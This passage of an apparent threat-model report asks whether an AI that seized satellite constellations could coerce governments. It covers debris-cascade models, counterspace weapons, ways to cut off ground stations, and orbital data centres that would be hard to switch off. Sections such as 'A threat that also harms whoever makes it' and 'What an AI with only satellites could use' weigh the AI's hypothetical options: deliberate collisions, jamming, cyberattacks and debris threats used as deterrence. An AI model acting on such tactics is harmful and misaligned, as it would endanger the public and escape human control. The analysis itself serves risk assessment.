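In Lewis's formula, losing command of a constellation changes one factor. He multiplies the collision terms for satellites that can manoeuvre by

εα + 1 − ε

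Here ε is the share of avoidance attempts that succeed, and α is the share of the collision risk that remains after a success. Lewis sets α at 0.01. If every attempt succeeds, the factor is 0.01. If 90 percent succeed, it is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1, or 0.109. If none do, it is 1. The collision rate for these satellites is therefore almost 11 times as high when a tenth of the manoeuvres fail as when all succeed, and 100 times as high when all fail.

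The critical size falls by less than that, because the factor does not apply to satellites that had already failed and so could not dodge fragments even before the loss of command. Suppose, for example, that failed satellites suffer half of all fragment strikes when avoidance is perfect.

| Avoidance attempts that succeed | Factor for satellites that can manoeuvre | Term for failed satellites | Sum | Critical size (perfect avoidance = 100) |
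|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 100 |
| 90% | 0.109 | 0.01 | 0.119 | 17 |
| None | 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 2 |

The critical size depends on the combined collision rate of working and failed satellites, so it falls to a sixth where the rate for working satellites rises elevenfold. Failed satellites matter more at higher altitudes. In the lowest orbits they soon fall out of orbit, and the critical size drops to nearly an eleventh. Higher up they can drift for decades and account for much more of the danger from the start, so the critical size falls less.

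E-Space's planned fleet of 453,963 satellites, each with a mass of 10 kg, is a more realistic example. In Lewis's model, the fleet stays below both thresholds if the satellites can manoeuvre. Without propulsion, the fleet exceeds the runaway threshold at every altitude above 360 km, and the highest planned orbit could hold fewer than 100 satellites.

The formula describes an equilibrium, in which the operator replaces every lost satellite, ε stays the same indefinitely, and the fragments have had time to reach a steady level. Setting ε to zero therefore shows what would eventually happen if nobody ever avoided a collision again, not whether an AI could start a runaway by taking a constellation's controls for a week. For a short outage, it is better to use Lewis's numbers to compare exposure. If avoidance normally removes 99 percent of the risk, a week without it exposes the satellites to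 as much danger as 100 ordinary weeks, or about two years. That is a serious amount of added danger for one week, but much less than a permanently lower critical size would suggest.

### The CRASH Clock

*An Orbital House of Cards* (Thiele, Heiland and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure for the short term, the CRASH (Collision Realization And Significant Harm) Clock. It estimates how long it would take, on average, for two tracked objects in low Earth orbit to come close enough for a possible collision if all satellites stopped manoeuvring.

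The calculation divides low Earth orbit into thin shells. For each pair of object types in a shell, such as satellites and debris, it multiplies together their two densities, the target area, the speed at which they meet and the volume of the shell. The sum over all pairs and shells is the expected number of possible collisions a day, and the clock, in days, is 1 divided by that number. A simulation that followed the objects' actual orbits produced close approaches at a rate within a factor of two of this estimate.

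The clock fell from 164 days in January 2018, before the first Starlink launches, to 5.5 days in June 2025. Outer Space Institute's *CRASH Clock* (2026) gives 3.8 days for January 2026 and 3.0 days for 20 March. The newest value, 2.5 days for 4 May 2026, is in the version of the paper published in the journal *Acta Astronautica*, according to FOD News' *New Peer-Reviewed Study Puts CRASH Clock LEO Collision Risk at 2.5 Days*.

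Many news reports from late 2025 gave 2.8 days, which came from the first preprint and referred to June 2025. Aaron Boley, one of the researchers, told Live Science (*Orbiting satellites could start crashing into one another*) that the team had come to think this was too short. The first version probably counted each pair of satellites twice, as A meeting B and as B meeting A. Its formula multiplies the density of satellites by itself without halving the result. In the revised paper, the expected time between close approaches in Starlink's densest shell doubled from 11 minutes to 22. The 2018 value rose by only about a third, from 121 days to 164, which fits this explanation because in 2018 a satellite was still more likely to meet a piece of debris than another satellite. The current value of 2.5 days is close to the withdrawn 2.8 only by coincidence, since operators launched many satellites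 in between.

The clock value for June 2025, 5.5 days, is an average wait, so a collision could happen sooner. If collisions occur at random and at a constant rate, the chance of at least one within t days is 1 − e^(−t/T), where T is the clock value. For the first 24 hours, that is 1 − e^(−1/5.5), or about 17 percent.

| Clock value | Within 1 day | Within 3 days | Within 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
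| 164 days (January 2018) | 0.6% | 2% | 4% |
| 23 days (June 2025, smaller satellites assumed) | 4% | 12% | 26% |
| 5.5 days (June 2025) | 17% | 42% | 72% |
| 2.5 days (May 2026) | 33% | 70% | 94% |

The second row changes only the assumed object sizes. The standard clock uses 10 metres, 5 metres and 10 centimetres for different classes of object. Thiele and colleagues also tried 4.8 metres and 2.4 metres for the two larger sizes, which raised the June 2025 value from 5.5 days to 23. They regard the standard clock as a measure of possible collisions and the longer one as closer to probable collisions, though they warn that the longer one may underestimate the risk. Satellites would therefore probably start breaking up somewhat later than the headline figure.

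The percentages apply to low Earth orbit as a whole. Scientific American's *Satellites Used to Have Months to Avoid Collisions* applies the 17 percent chance to the average satellite, but that would mean thousands of dangerous encounters a day. *Effects of a Nuclear Detonation in Low Earth Orbit* (2026) adapts the clock to a case where radiation disables many satellites at once, and it states that the clock measures the wait for an event anywhere in the population. The engineer Aaron Rosengren, who was not involved in the research, told Scientific American that the exact number matters less than the trend, and the trend is clear under either set of sizes.

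An AI could produce most of this effect without controlling every operator's satellites. Counting only encounters that involve Starlink, the clock in June 2025 was about 6 days, compared with 5.5 for all encounters. The wait would be somewhat longer than 6 days if only Starlink stopped manoeuvring, because other operators could still move their satellites out of the way.

### When chance alone starts a cascade

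Thresholds make a debris cascade look more predictable than it is. In most models, an orbit is safe just below the threshold and unsafe just above it. *Stochastic Dynamics of Low Earth Orbit Near Full Capacity* (Behera, Gopalan and Honnappa, 2026) argues that near the threshold, chance can determine whether a cascade occurs.

In the model by Behera and colleagues, operators launch satellites, drag brings down both intact satellites and fragments, and collisions turn satellites into fragments. Each event happens at random, with a given average rate. The researchers then work out how the two populations behave when they are very large and fragments greatly outnumber satellites.

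How debris behaves depends on the timescale. Over a short period, the number of satellites fluctuates while the number of fragments appears constant. Over a longer period, the number of fragments follows a smooth average path, with the usual threshold for runaway growth. Over the longest period, chance has the most influence when fragments are created and removed at almost the same rate, because the average path is then nearly flat. A few unlucky collisions leave more fragments, which make further collisions more likely. This feedback can cause runaway growth even when the average rates would not.

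An AI might be able to coerce governments without pushing the amount of debris in an orbit past the critical level, since a smaller addition near that limit could be enough. But the AI could not know beforehand whether a given amount of debris would start a cascade or slowly clear. The result might take decades to emerge, and governments could hope that the debris would clear.

The model also provides little information about the actual odds of a cascade. Behera and colleagues assume for simplicity that each destroyed satellite leaves one dangerous fragment, whereas Lewis uses 112, and they do not estimate how likely a cascade is in the real low Earth orbit or when it would happen. The route they found is the slowest of the three, so it is not evidence that a cascade could develop within days.

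### Could a cascade begin in three days?

In The Space Review's scenario, intruders stop 200 satellites from accepting commands, and a cascade of collisions follows. The first collision happens within a day. Within two days, fragments are crossing the paths of other satellites, and within three, collisions in the most crowded band are producing debris faster than drag removes it. The article describes this as "not a forecast", but also refers to recent modelling work, which it does not name, with timelines of days.

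A first collision within a day is unlikely if only 200 satellites lose control. The May 2026 clock gives a 33 percent chance, but it assumes that all of the roughly 15,000 working satellites in low Earth orbit stop manoeuvring. The scenario disables about one in 75. If the risk fell in proportion, the average wait would be about six months instead of 2.5 days. The wait could be longer because working satellites can dodge disabled ones. It could be shorter if all 200 were in the busiest shells, though a collision within a day would still be unlikely.

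A bigger problem with the claim about the cascade is that fragments take much longer to hit new targets than the scenario allows. Thiele and colleagues put the average density of Starlink's main shell, at about 550 km, at 2 satellites in every 10 million cubic kilometres. A rough calculation assumes that two satellites collide there and leave 224 fragments heavy enough to destroy another, that all of them stay in the shell, and that no satellite dodges. At 10 km a second, and with a target area of about 40 square metres for a current Starlink satellite, the fragments would take 21 months on average to destroy one more. If every one of the roughly 2,400 fragments that trackers catalogued after the Iridium collision were heavy enough, the average would still be about two months.

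Satellites that nobody was steering would hit each other much sooner than that. In the first weeks of a complete outage, nearly all collisions would therefore come from the lack of steering rather than earlier debris, and restoring control would prevent most later collisions. The danger would grow if the outage continued. A month at the May 2026 rate might produce a dozen collisions, and if they all happened in the main shell, their fragments would destroy another satellite about every eight weeks.

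The 2009 collision is also some evidence. It destroyed two satellites at 780 km, which Kessler and Anz-Meador placed well above the unstable threshold and just below the runaway region, but no rapid chain of collisions followed.

The scenario's claim that collisions are producing debris faster than drag removes it on the third day could still be literally true. According to Lewis and Kessler, that was already the long-run tendency across much of low Earth orbit in March 2025, if satellites did not dodge. No one would notice the threshold being crossed. People fear the growth that follows, and Thiele and colleagues expect its first phase to take decades to centuries. Researchers have long worked on that scale. Kessler (1991), in *Collisional Cascading*, reported predictions that random collisions would become a significant source of debris, possibly within the next century. Krisko, Opiela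 and Kessler (2001), in *The critical density theory in LEO as analyzed by EVOLVE 4.0*, ran NASA's debris model over 1,000 years.

Boley was reluctant to give Live Science a timeframe for a cascade, because nobody knows how the later collisions would unfold. He and his colleagues compare a major collision to the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989. The collision would leave a lasting mess, and satellites would keep operating around it at higher risk.

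None of these models covers deliberate collisions. An AI that controlled the thrusters could in principle destroy many more satellites than chance collisions would during an outage of the same length. Even then, most of the early destruction would come directly from the collisions it arranged. The result would be a large, one-off loss of satellites, followed by a debris problem that developed over months and years.

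### Why altitude matters

How long debris stays in orbit depends mostly on air drag, which weakens with altitude. The United States destroyed the satellite P-78 at 525 km in 1985, and all 285 catalogued fragments came down within about 15 years. Many of the fragments from the 2007 and 2009 break-ups, at 860 and 780 km, will stay up for decades or centuries. Below about 400 km, even whole satellites fall within months or a few years once they stop using their engines.

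Even at 400 km, a constellation can exceed the unstable threshold if its owner keeps replacing the satellites, because each replacement is a new target for debris. But if operators stopped launching into a damaged low orbit, drag would remove both the satellites and the fragments, and operators could return after a few years. At 900 km, stopping launches would achieve little within a human lifetime, since the old satellites and rocket stages already there would continue to collide.

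The most valuable satellites in low Earth orbit fly mostly where debris clears fastest, which makes it harder to use debris to hold them hostage. Starlink accounts for the peaks in density between about 350 and 550 km. Far fewer satellites that people depend on every day orbit above about 800 km, where debris would last longest.

An AI that had captured a low constellation could try to raise it before causing collisions. Lewis assumes that constellation satellites climb at 5 centimetres a second, or a little over 4 km a day. At that rate, the climb from 550 km to 800 km would take about two months. Everyone who tracks objects in orbit would be able to see it, and governments would have that long to respond.

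The planned orbital data centres could make high orbits more valuable targets. Stampede would fly between 700 and 1,000 km, and Project Sunrise between 500 and 1,800 km. If companies put expensive computing there, an attacker could threaten it with debris that would take a very long time to clear.

Debris in low Earth orbit would endanger satellite internet, much of the world's imaging, the space stations and the future use of low orbits. It would not reach navigation satellites or those in geostationary orbit, which fly far higher. Losing what is in low orbit would be serious, but it would do less immediate economic damage than losing satellite navigation.

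### A threat that also harms whoever makes it

In the takeover scenario the AI has no resources except its captured satellites. If it filled their orbits with debris, it would lose them along with everyone else's, and it would then have no cameras, no communications and no way to make further demands. A government that understood this would have good reason to doubt the threat. It could doubt the same threat from SpaceX, which owns most of the satellites in low Earth orbit and would lose more than any other owner if collisions cascaded there.

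Debris is also a poor tool for compellence, in which the coercer usually has to start doing harm and then stop when the victim complies. An AI that destroyed a few satellites to prove it was serious could not undo the damage as a reward for compliance. The Space Review notes that engineers have demonstrated the main steps of capturing debris, but that removing large objects remains rare and expensive. Each demonstration would also make the orbit less worth saving.

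Debris from an attack on American satellites at 550 km would also endanger Chinese, Indian and European ones, so a threat against one government could bring the others into the conflict on that government's side. A service outage is easier to target, because the AI can choose which customers to cut off.

The threat makes most sense as deterrence, in the form "leave me alone or I will destroy this orbit". It would be more believable from an AI that ran on the ground and had money or human allies, because it could survive the loss of its satellites, than from one that ran in low Earth orbit and would be threatening to destroy itself. An AI that expected to lose its satellites anyway would give up little by wrecking them, but it would also gain little unless it cared about punishing its opponents or had committed itself beforehand to carrying out the threat.

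The risk of debris might deter a government from acting against the AI even if the AI never made a threat. Cutting the AI's command link could leave thousands of satellites without an operator, which is close to the situation the CRASH Clock describes. Starlink satellites can dodge on their own while they receive collision warnings, so the government would want to block the AI's commands without blocking the warnings. Otherwise, it would have to regain control within days or accept a growing chance of causing the first collision itself.

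## Whether governments could disable the satellites

The argument that an AI would soon lose its captured satellites assumes that governments could retake them, cut them off or destroy them. Governments have worked on ways to do this since the 1950s. Four countries have destroyed their own satellites in tests, and several now jam or hack satellite services in wartime, but no government has tried to disable a constellation of thousands of satellites.

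### Five ways to attack a satellite

A counterspace capability is any means of disrupting, deceiving, degrading or destroying a space system, including its ground stations and communication links. The Secure World Foundation's April 2026 survey sorts these capabilities into five classes and covers 13 countries that are developing them: the United States, Russia, China, India, Australia, France, Germany, Iran, Israel, Japan, North Korea, South Korea and the United Kingdom.

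| Class | Effect | Can the attacker undo it? | Debris | Who has tested or used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-ascent | A missile from Earth rams the satellite | No | Hundreds or thousands of pieces | The United States, Russia, China and India, in tests |
| Co-orbital | Another satellite rams, grabs, jams or damages it | Depends on the method | From none to hundreds of pieces | The Soviet Union destroyed targets; Russia, China and the United States practise close approaches |
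| Electronic | Radio signals drown out or imitate the real ones | Yes, by switching off the transmitter | None | Russia, Ukraine and Iran in conflicts; the United States, Israel and North Korea have shown they can |
| Directed energy | A laser or microwave beam dazzles or damages it | Dazzling yes, damage no | Usually none | Russia and China have ground-based lasers |
| Cyber | Intruders interfere with the computers that run it or its customers' equipment | Sometimes | None, unless it leads to a collision | Russia against Viasat; both sides in the war in Ukraine |

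A direct-ascent weapon is a missile that carries a small guided vehicle. Once the rocket has burned out, the vehicle separates, finds the satellite with its sensors and steers into its path. The vehicle never reaches orbital speed and doesn't need to, because the satellite runs into it at more than 7 km a second. Missile defence interceptors work in nearly the same way. Secure World Foundation's *U.S. Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024) notes that the United States has no acknowledged anti-satellite missile in service, but that in 2008 the Navy made a one-time software change to three missile defence interceptors so that they could hit a satellite.

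A co-orbital weapon goes into orbit and then approaches its target, either at once or after a long wait. Inspecting or repairing a satellite requires the same manoeuvres, so outsiders often can't tell whether a spacecraft is a weapon. In 2022 the Chinese satellite SJ-21 moved a dead navigation satellite to a disposal orbit above the geostationary belt, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet*. A spacecraft that can do this might also be able to move a working satellite.

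Lasers on the ground can dazzle a satellite's camera while the beam is on it, and stronger ones can ruin the sensor. Since 2018 Russia has given a laser called Peresvet to five of its missile divisions to hide the movement of their launchers. The U.S. Space Force thinks that by the late 2020s China could have lasers powerful enough to damage a satellite's structure. *Space Force officer shares intelligence on threats to space systems* (Werner, 2026) also describes a Chinese research paper about a ground-based microwave weapon. But blinding a camera doesn't affect a satellite's radios, so today's lasers are a much bigger threat to imaging satellites than to an internet constellation.

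In current wars, armed forces use only the non-destructive means. Jamming is very common. Victoria Samson, one of the survey's editors, said that "pretty much everyone jams" at an event recorded in CSIS's *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026). China may be an exception, as Breaking Defense's *As more nations seek counterspace chops, GPS jamming also rises* reports that the survey found no public evidence of China using its jammers in military operations.

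*The Counterspace Surge* (Samson and Brett, 2026) counts 161 cyber operations against the space sector in the war in Ukraine between February 2022 and March 2025, aimed at 72 organisations. Some of the attackers knew little about their targets. A pro-Russian group called for an attack on ICEYE, a Finnish company that sells radar images to Ukraine, but gave its followers the address of a European Space Agency website.

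Samson thinks countries have avoided destructive attacks because the debris would spoil orbits they want to use. Clayton Swope, an analyst at the think tank CSIS, worries that this restraint is weaker in Russia, which has less invested in space. A government whose satellites an AI had already captured would have less to lose from the debris, and so less reason to hold back.

### What the tests left behind

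| Year | Test | Altitude | Catalogued debris | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Bold Orion (United States) | 200 km | None | – |
| 1962 | Starfish Prime (United States) | About 400 km | None | Left radiation instead |
| 1967–1982 | Soviet co-orbital interceptors | 230–1,000 km | Nearly 900 | Depends on the altitude |
| 1985 | Solwind (United States) | 525–555 km | 285 | All down by 2004 |
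| 2007 | Fengyun-1C (China) | 865 km | About 3,530 | Much of it will stay up for decades |
| 2008 | USA-193 (United States) | 240–270 km | 174 | All down within about two years |
| 2019 | Microsat-R (India) | About 280 km | About 130 | All down within about three years |
| 2021 | Cosmos 1408 (Russia) | 480 km | More than 1,800 | Some still in orbit |

Early anti-satellite tests only had to bring a missile near its target. In October 1959 an American aircraft launched a Bold Orion missile that passed within 6.4 km of the satellite Explorer VI, which was close enough for a nuclear warhead to be effective but too far for an ordinary one.

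In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton nuclear weapon high above the Pacific in a test called Starfish Prime. The test did not target any satellites, but the Earth's magnetic field trapped many of the electrons released by the explosion, and over the following months this radiation disabled at least six. One was Telstar 1, which had relayed the first live transatlantic television pictures. The United States nevertheless kept nuclear-armed anti-satellite missiles on Johnston Atoll until the early 1970s. They could reach 1,300 km and had a likely kill radius of 8 km.

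The Soviet Union tried to destroy satellites without nuclear warheads. Its interceptor entered orbit, changed course several times to pass close to the target, and exploded, throwing out shrapnel that was effective to about 50 metres. Soviet engineers supplied their own targets and knew exactly where they were, but Secure World Foundation's *Russian Co-orbital Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024) lists six interceptors that missed or failed between 1977 and 1981.

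The United States destroyed the Solwind satellite in 1985 with a missile fired from an F-15 fighter. China hit Fengyun-1C, an old weather satellite, in 2007 with a ground-based missile. According to Secure World Foundation's *Chinese Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024), China has carried out more than a dozen tests since 2005, but only the 2007 test left long-lived debris. A government can show most of what such a weapon can do by flying it past a target or by hitting a ballistic missile, whose debris falls back to Earth.

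The American test of 2008 and the Indian test of 2019 were in very low orbits. In November 2021, Russia struck Cosmos 1408, a dead Soviet satellite, at an altitude of about 480 km (Carnegie Endowment, 2021). The seven people on the International Space Station, two of them Russian, had to take shelter several times (Arms Control Association, *Russian ASAT Test Creates Massive Debris*). The US military counted 1,500 trackable pieces of debris within a day and expected hundreds of thousands of smaller ones.

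Trackers have catalogued 6,904 pieces of debris from anti-satellite tests, of which 2,773 are still in orbit. About half of the 6,904 pieces came from Fengyun-1C. A year earlier, the total was 6,851, with 2,920 still in orbit, according to Secure World Foundation's *2025 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2025). The number in orbit therefore fell by about 5 percent.

The altitude of a collision strongly affects how long the debris stays in orbit. Some fragments gain speed and climb much higher, but their orbits still bring them back to about the altitude where the collision happened. After a hit at 250 km, every fragment therefore passes through fairly thick air about every hour and a half, and drag soon brings it down. Many fragments from a hit at 865 km never drop below that height, where there is very little air to slow them.

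Most Starlink satellites fly low enough that shooting them down would leave debris for years, but not for centuries.

### The moratorium and its gaps

On 18 April 2022, five months after the Cosmos 1408 test, the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles. The Secure World Foundation said the pledge made official what had been unstated American policy since 2008 (*Secure World Foundation Applauds U.S. Government Policy Regarding ASAT Testing*, SatNews, 2022). More than 30 other countries have since made the same promise. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly called on all states not to carry out such tests, but China and Russia voted against the resolution.

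The American pledge still stands, and no country is known to have destroyed a satellite with a missile since it was made. But the Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome* points out that the United States has never written the pledge into law, so a president could drop it at any time.

The pledge also doesn't cover attacks in wartime, tests that deliberately miss, or weapons already in orbit. Swope expects that a US test of an orbiting missile interceptor against a target in space would create debris, but the government could argue that it had kept its pledge because it had fired nothing from Earth.

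That gap matters more than it did in 2022. On 14 September 2026, the US Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, announced that the United States has "on-orbit space control weapons". This was the first time the country had acknowledged having weapons in space, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026). Meink did not say whether the weapons destroy their targets or only interfere with them.

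China tested a weapon in low Earth orbit in October, and the Pentagon confirmed the test on 1 December. *Pentagon “Aware” Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) cites a Reuters report in which unnamed sources said the test left no dangerous debris. One of them described the weapon as part of a system that could hit another satellite with a missile or projectile. *U.S. and Chinese space weapons tests raise arms control stakes* (Arete News, 2026) describes it as a missile defence weapon. Both descriptions could be right, since an interceptor that can hit a missile in space can often hit a satellite.

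Governments are also sharing less information about what they have in orbit. Russia has told the United Nations that it will stop reporting its military satellites, 50 years into an agreement to report them (Gohd, 2026, *Russia tells the UN it will no longer report its military satellites*).

A government could still shoot at satellites that an AI had captured, since the moratorium does not forbid it and the weapons exist. But there are far too many satellites to shoot them all down.

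### Why shooting satellites down does not scale

Missiles have destroyed five satellites since 1985. Starlink alone has more than 11,000, and the AI in the takeover scenario holds up to 3,000.

If a government had 500 suitable interceptors and every one hit, it would destroy less than 5 percent of Starlink, or a sixth of the AI's fleet. A stock of 500 would be large by past standards. The US Air Force planned to buy 112 of the type of missile that destroyed Solwind, but the programme produced only 15, five of which were used in test flights, before the Reagan administration cancelled it in 1988. A ground-based missile can also reach only satellites that pass near its launch site, so the attack would take time even with enough missiles.

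Lewis and Kessler give 112 as the typical number of fragments per hit that are heavy enough to destroy a similar satellite. At that rate, 500 hits would produce about 56,000 such fragments, more than the number of objects that trackers now follow in orbit. The government would have done much of the damage that an AI might threaten to do, and most of the AI's satellites would still be working.

In a war between states, the owner could also replace its losses. The world's total of active satellites has recently grown by about 300 a month, and at that rate the owner of a large constellation could replace 500 satellites in about two months. An AI with no rockets couldn't do this, but the government would still need thousands of interceptors, far more than any country is known to have.

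Missiles would be more useful against a few exceptional spacecraft. If the AI had one or two satellites that could dock with others, or a small number with unusually good cameras, destroying those might be worth the debris. Many of the few hundred active satellites in geostationary orbit are also individually important, but no country has shown that it can hit one there. In 2013 China launched an object that reached about 30,000 km, and US intelligence believes that China intends to build weapons that can reach geostationary orbit. There is no air at that height to clear the debris, so even one hit would leave a permanent hazard.

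### The nuclear answer to large constellations

Russia has a working anti-satellite missile, but its military writers are still looking for a way to counter Starlink. In *Taking LEO Off the Board*, Stein (2026) examined articles in *Military Thought*, a journal connected to the Russian defence ministry. Several writers regard Western commercial constellations as legitimate targets because Ukraine uses them. They also recognise that such networks can recover quickly from partial losses.

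Proposals published in a journal for disabling the satellites include blinding them with lasers and attacking their ground control centres with precision weapons. Clouds of material released 5 to 8 km up would block signals between the ground and the satellites, though only temporarily and over a limited area. A more ambitious proposal is to put jamming satellites into the same orbits as Starlink's, where each could disrupt many others. Nobody has shown that any of these methods work.

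Stein argues that the size of the constellations and American plans for missile interceptors in orbit are pushing Russia towards a nuclear anti-satellite weapon. A nuclear explosion in space damages satellites through radiation, since there is no air to carry a blast wave. X-rays damage the satellites nearby, and trapped electrons then raise the radiation level across many orbits, as they did after the Starfish Prime test. Satellites on the other side of the Earth during the explosion can fail weeks later, so one weapon could disable a large part of a constellation.

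Russia is developing a satellite designed to carry a nuclear weapon, according to a U.S. Space Force fact sheet current to July 2026. Russia has put a satellite into an unusual, high-radiation orbit, possibly to test electronics for such a weapon. Stein reports that this satellite appears to have failed. In *Space Threat Assessment 2025*, Swope, Bingen and colleagues (2025) found no public information about how close Russia was to launching the weapon itself, and no government has said since then that a nuclear weapon is in orbit. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans placing nuclear weapons in orbit. In April 2024 Russia vetoed a UN Security Council resolution that reaffirmed the treaty, and China abstained.

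A nuclear weapon detonated in space is the only known weapon that could disable thousands of satellites at once. A government that wanted to stop an AI could launch one from Earth and would not need to have one in orbit already. The United States used a ground-launched missile for Starfish Prime, its 1962 nuclear test in space, and any country with nuclear-armed long-range missiles could probably do something similar.

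The radiation would also damage the government's own satellites and those of every other country, leaving thousands of dead spacecraft that nobody could steer. A government might consider such an attack only if it thought losing the use of most of low Earth orbit was better than leaving the AI in control. Still, an AI could not make itself safe from attack just by controlling more satellites.

### Cutting off ground stations

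The best way to stop an AI that runs on the ground from using satellites is to cut off its access to antennas, which are much easier to reach than satellites. A technician could disconnect a station in minutes if the operator cooperated, and otherwise the police could disconnect it.

A shutdown of ground stations has to be nearly complete. Operators often have stations in several countries and rent others. Where satellites pass data to each other by laser, as most of Starlink's do, a single working station might be able to send commands to satellites on the far side of the world. The government would therefore need other countries to shut down stations too, preferably at the same time. Most would want to help against an intruder that threatened everyone, but a country might refuse if the AI was helping it or if it was an enemy of the government asking.

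Closing the ground stations would also not stop the satellites from carrying out stored instructions, and it would lock out the owner, who would have to regain access within days to limit the risk of collisions. Changing the cryptographic keys and keeping at least one trusted station running would be much better, but the owner could do this only if the AI had not already changed the keys.

Recent events suggest that the satellite owner's help is more useful to a government than most weapons. When Russian troops began using Starlink in Ukraine, the Ukrainian government worked with SpaceX to shut them out. Iran had no such help when it tried to cut its population off from Starlink during protests in January 2026. It sent false navigation signals to the terminals, which could then no longer determine their location or connect properly. This worked at first, but the problem was soon fixed.

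The US war with Iran is a less encouraging case for governments. Iran had only about 14 satellites, and senior American officers announced they had achieved "space superiority" over it. Samson doubted this because Iran could still get satellite images from Russia and China, including from Chinese companies. Destroying an opponent's own satellites and control centres achieves much less if someone else will sell it the same service. An AI that everyone opposed could not buy such services, but a group of people using an AI might be able to.

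The assumption that a government could disable the satellites is also more plausible when the operator works on its territory. The United States could send officials into SpaceX's control rooms at short notice. China could not do so without attacking the United States, so it would find a hostile Starlink far harder to stop.

### Jamming the links and approaching in orbit

A government that couldn't reach the ground stations could jam the signals instead. One option is to put a jammer near the customers, where it can stop their receivers from picking up the satellite's signal. This protects a city from hijacked broadcasts, for example, but it also cuts off any useful service, and the satellite keeps working everywhere else.

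To block the AI's commands by jamming, a government would have to overwhelm the receiver on the satellite. This is easiest in geostationary orbit, where the satellite stays in the same part of the sky. A satellite in low Earth orbit soon moves out of the jammer's range, and the AI could contact it from a station somewhere else. The government would need jammers near every station the AI could use, or all around the world. The United States has at least one type of jammer in service against communication satellites, but nobody has shown that jamming can isolate a whole constellation from its operator.

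Jamming has an important advantage over missiles because the government can switch it off. An owner who regained control would still have a working satellite. But a jammer may block the owner's commands and collision warnings along with the AI's orders.

The last option is to send another spacecraft. Approaching a satellite takes little fuel if both already orbit in the same plane, but turning an orbit to match another takes much more. The required change in velocity is 2v sin(θ/2), where v is the spacecraft's speed and θ is the angle of the turn. At 7.6 km a second, a turn of 10 degrees requires a change of about 1.3 km a second, which is more than many satellites can manage in their lifetimes. An attacker can save fuel by waiting for the two orbits to drift into the same plane, but this may take months.

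In May 2026, Russia used a lot of fuel to place four satellites close to a Western commercial radar satellite that Ukraine uses. Swope considers this threatening because ordinary satellites have no reason to share an orbital plane with another country's spacecraft. Nothing suggests that the Russian satellites did any damage. The episode shows how much effort it takes to threaten one satellite, and using four spacecraft per target would be impractical against a constellation spread over dozens of orbital planes.

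Geostationary satellites are easier to visit because nearly all of them circle above the equator in the same plane. SJ-21 removed the dead navigation satellite there, and later docked with another Chinese satellite, SJ-25, apparently to test refuelling. But one manoeuvre during those dockings used as much fuel as a satellite normally needs for about six years. A government might use such spacecraft to remove a few captured satellites, one at a time, without making debris.

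The US military is trying to get better at this. In September 2026 it held its first live exercise in manoeuvring satellites together, in low, medium and geosynchronous orbits. A day or so after Meink's announcement, General Stephen Whiting, head of US Space Command, said that the Space Force "still has a long way to go" in targeting enemy spacecraft.

### What an AI with only satellites could use

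An AI could use some of these methods against governments and other operators. If its only assets were captured commercial satellites, it would have few options.

An autonomous AI system could not use direct-ascent weapons, which need missiles and launch sites, and it would have no nuclear weapons. Directed energy would also be of little use, because the lasers on many commercial satellites are for communication and are far too weak to damage another spacecraft.

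Co-orbital attack is more plausible, since any satellite that can manoeuvre could in principle ram another object. But commercial satellites make poor weapons, because most have weak thrusters and lack the sensors that a purpose-built interceptor uses to find its target and the engines it uses to correct its course in the last seconds. Many targets could also move away, given some warning. The AI would have a better chance of hitting dead satellites or ones it controlled, but those collisions would create debris without destroying anything its opponents were using.

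The one or two captured satellites that could dock would each be more dangerous than the others, because they might push or disable another spacecraft. But they would have the same fuel limits as a government's spacecraft.

Electronic attack would suit the AI best, because it is reversible and communication satellites are already powerful transmitters. The AI could interfere with other services that use the same frequencies, though not with GPS unless its satellites carried suitable radios. Radar satellites might be able to disturb other radars, and Swope speculated that this might be a purpose of the four Russian satellites. A satellite is hundreds of kilometres from its target receivers, whereas a jammer on the ground can be very close, so the AI would need a strong signal or a sensitive target.

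An AI could also still carry out cyberattacks. From inside an operator's network, it could send harmful commands to customers' equipment, as the intruders did to Viasat's modems, or try to break into other operators. But these attacks would depend on its hacking skill and its connection to the ground, and the satellites themselves would add little.

None of these means would let the AI stop the police from entering a ground station, which would be the most effective measure against it. The AI could still punish a government for trying, by cutting off customers or jamming other satellites.

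The weapons that the United States and China now have in orbit could change this if an AI gained command of them. So could Golden Dome's interceptors, if the United States builds them and lets software decide when to fire. Samson points out that an interceptor in orbit can aim up as well as down. These weapons would give an AI equipment designed for attacking satellites, but it would quickly run short of ammunition and could not get more unless someone on Earth launched it.

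## Whether AI computing in orbit would be harder to switch off

Several companies want to run AI models in solar-powered orbital data centres, which police could not physically reach. This would protect an AI from some government actions, but the AI would depend on rockets for new hardware and on links to the ground for any influence over people.

### What is in orbit now

The best-known working example is China's Three-Body Computing Constellation, 12 satellites launched in May 2025 that orbit about 500 km up. After nearly nine months of tests, they could exchange data with each other and run AI models, according to eHangzhou's *China demonstrates AI computing power in outer space with satellite network breakthrough* (2026). The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026) reported that they had 10 models on board by June 2026. One of these analyses images of the Earth and has 8 billion parameters,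 the numbers adjusted during training. The constellation's main purpose is to process data where the satellites collect it, since nearly 90 percent of satellite data never reaches the ground.

In November 2025 the satellites also ran Qwen3, a general-purpose language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Operators sent questions up and received answers in under two minutes, according to ARY News' *Alibaba's Qwen-3 becomes first AI model to operate in orbit*. The company that uploaded the model, GuoXing Aerospace, plans a network of 2,800 satellites.

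Nothing now in orbit could host a leading AI system at a useful scale. The US start-up Starcloud launched a test satellite in 2025 with one Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI. Meta has trained a model on a cluster of 16,384 H100s.

### What the Starmind authorisation allows

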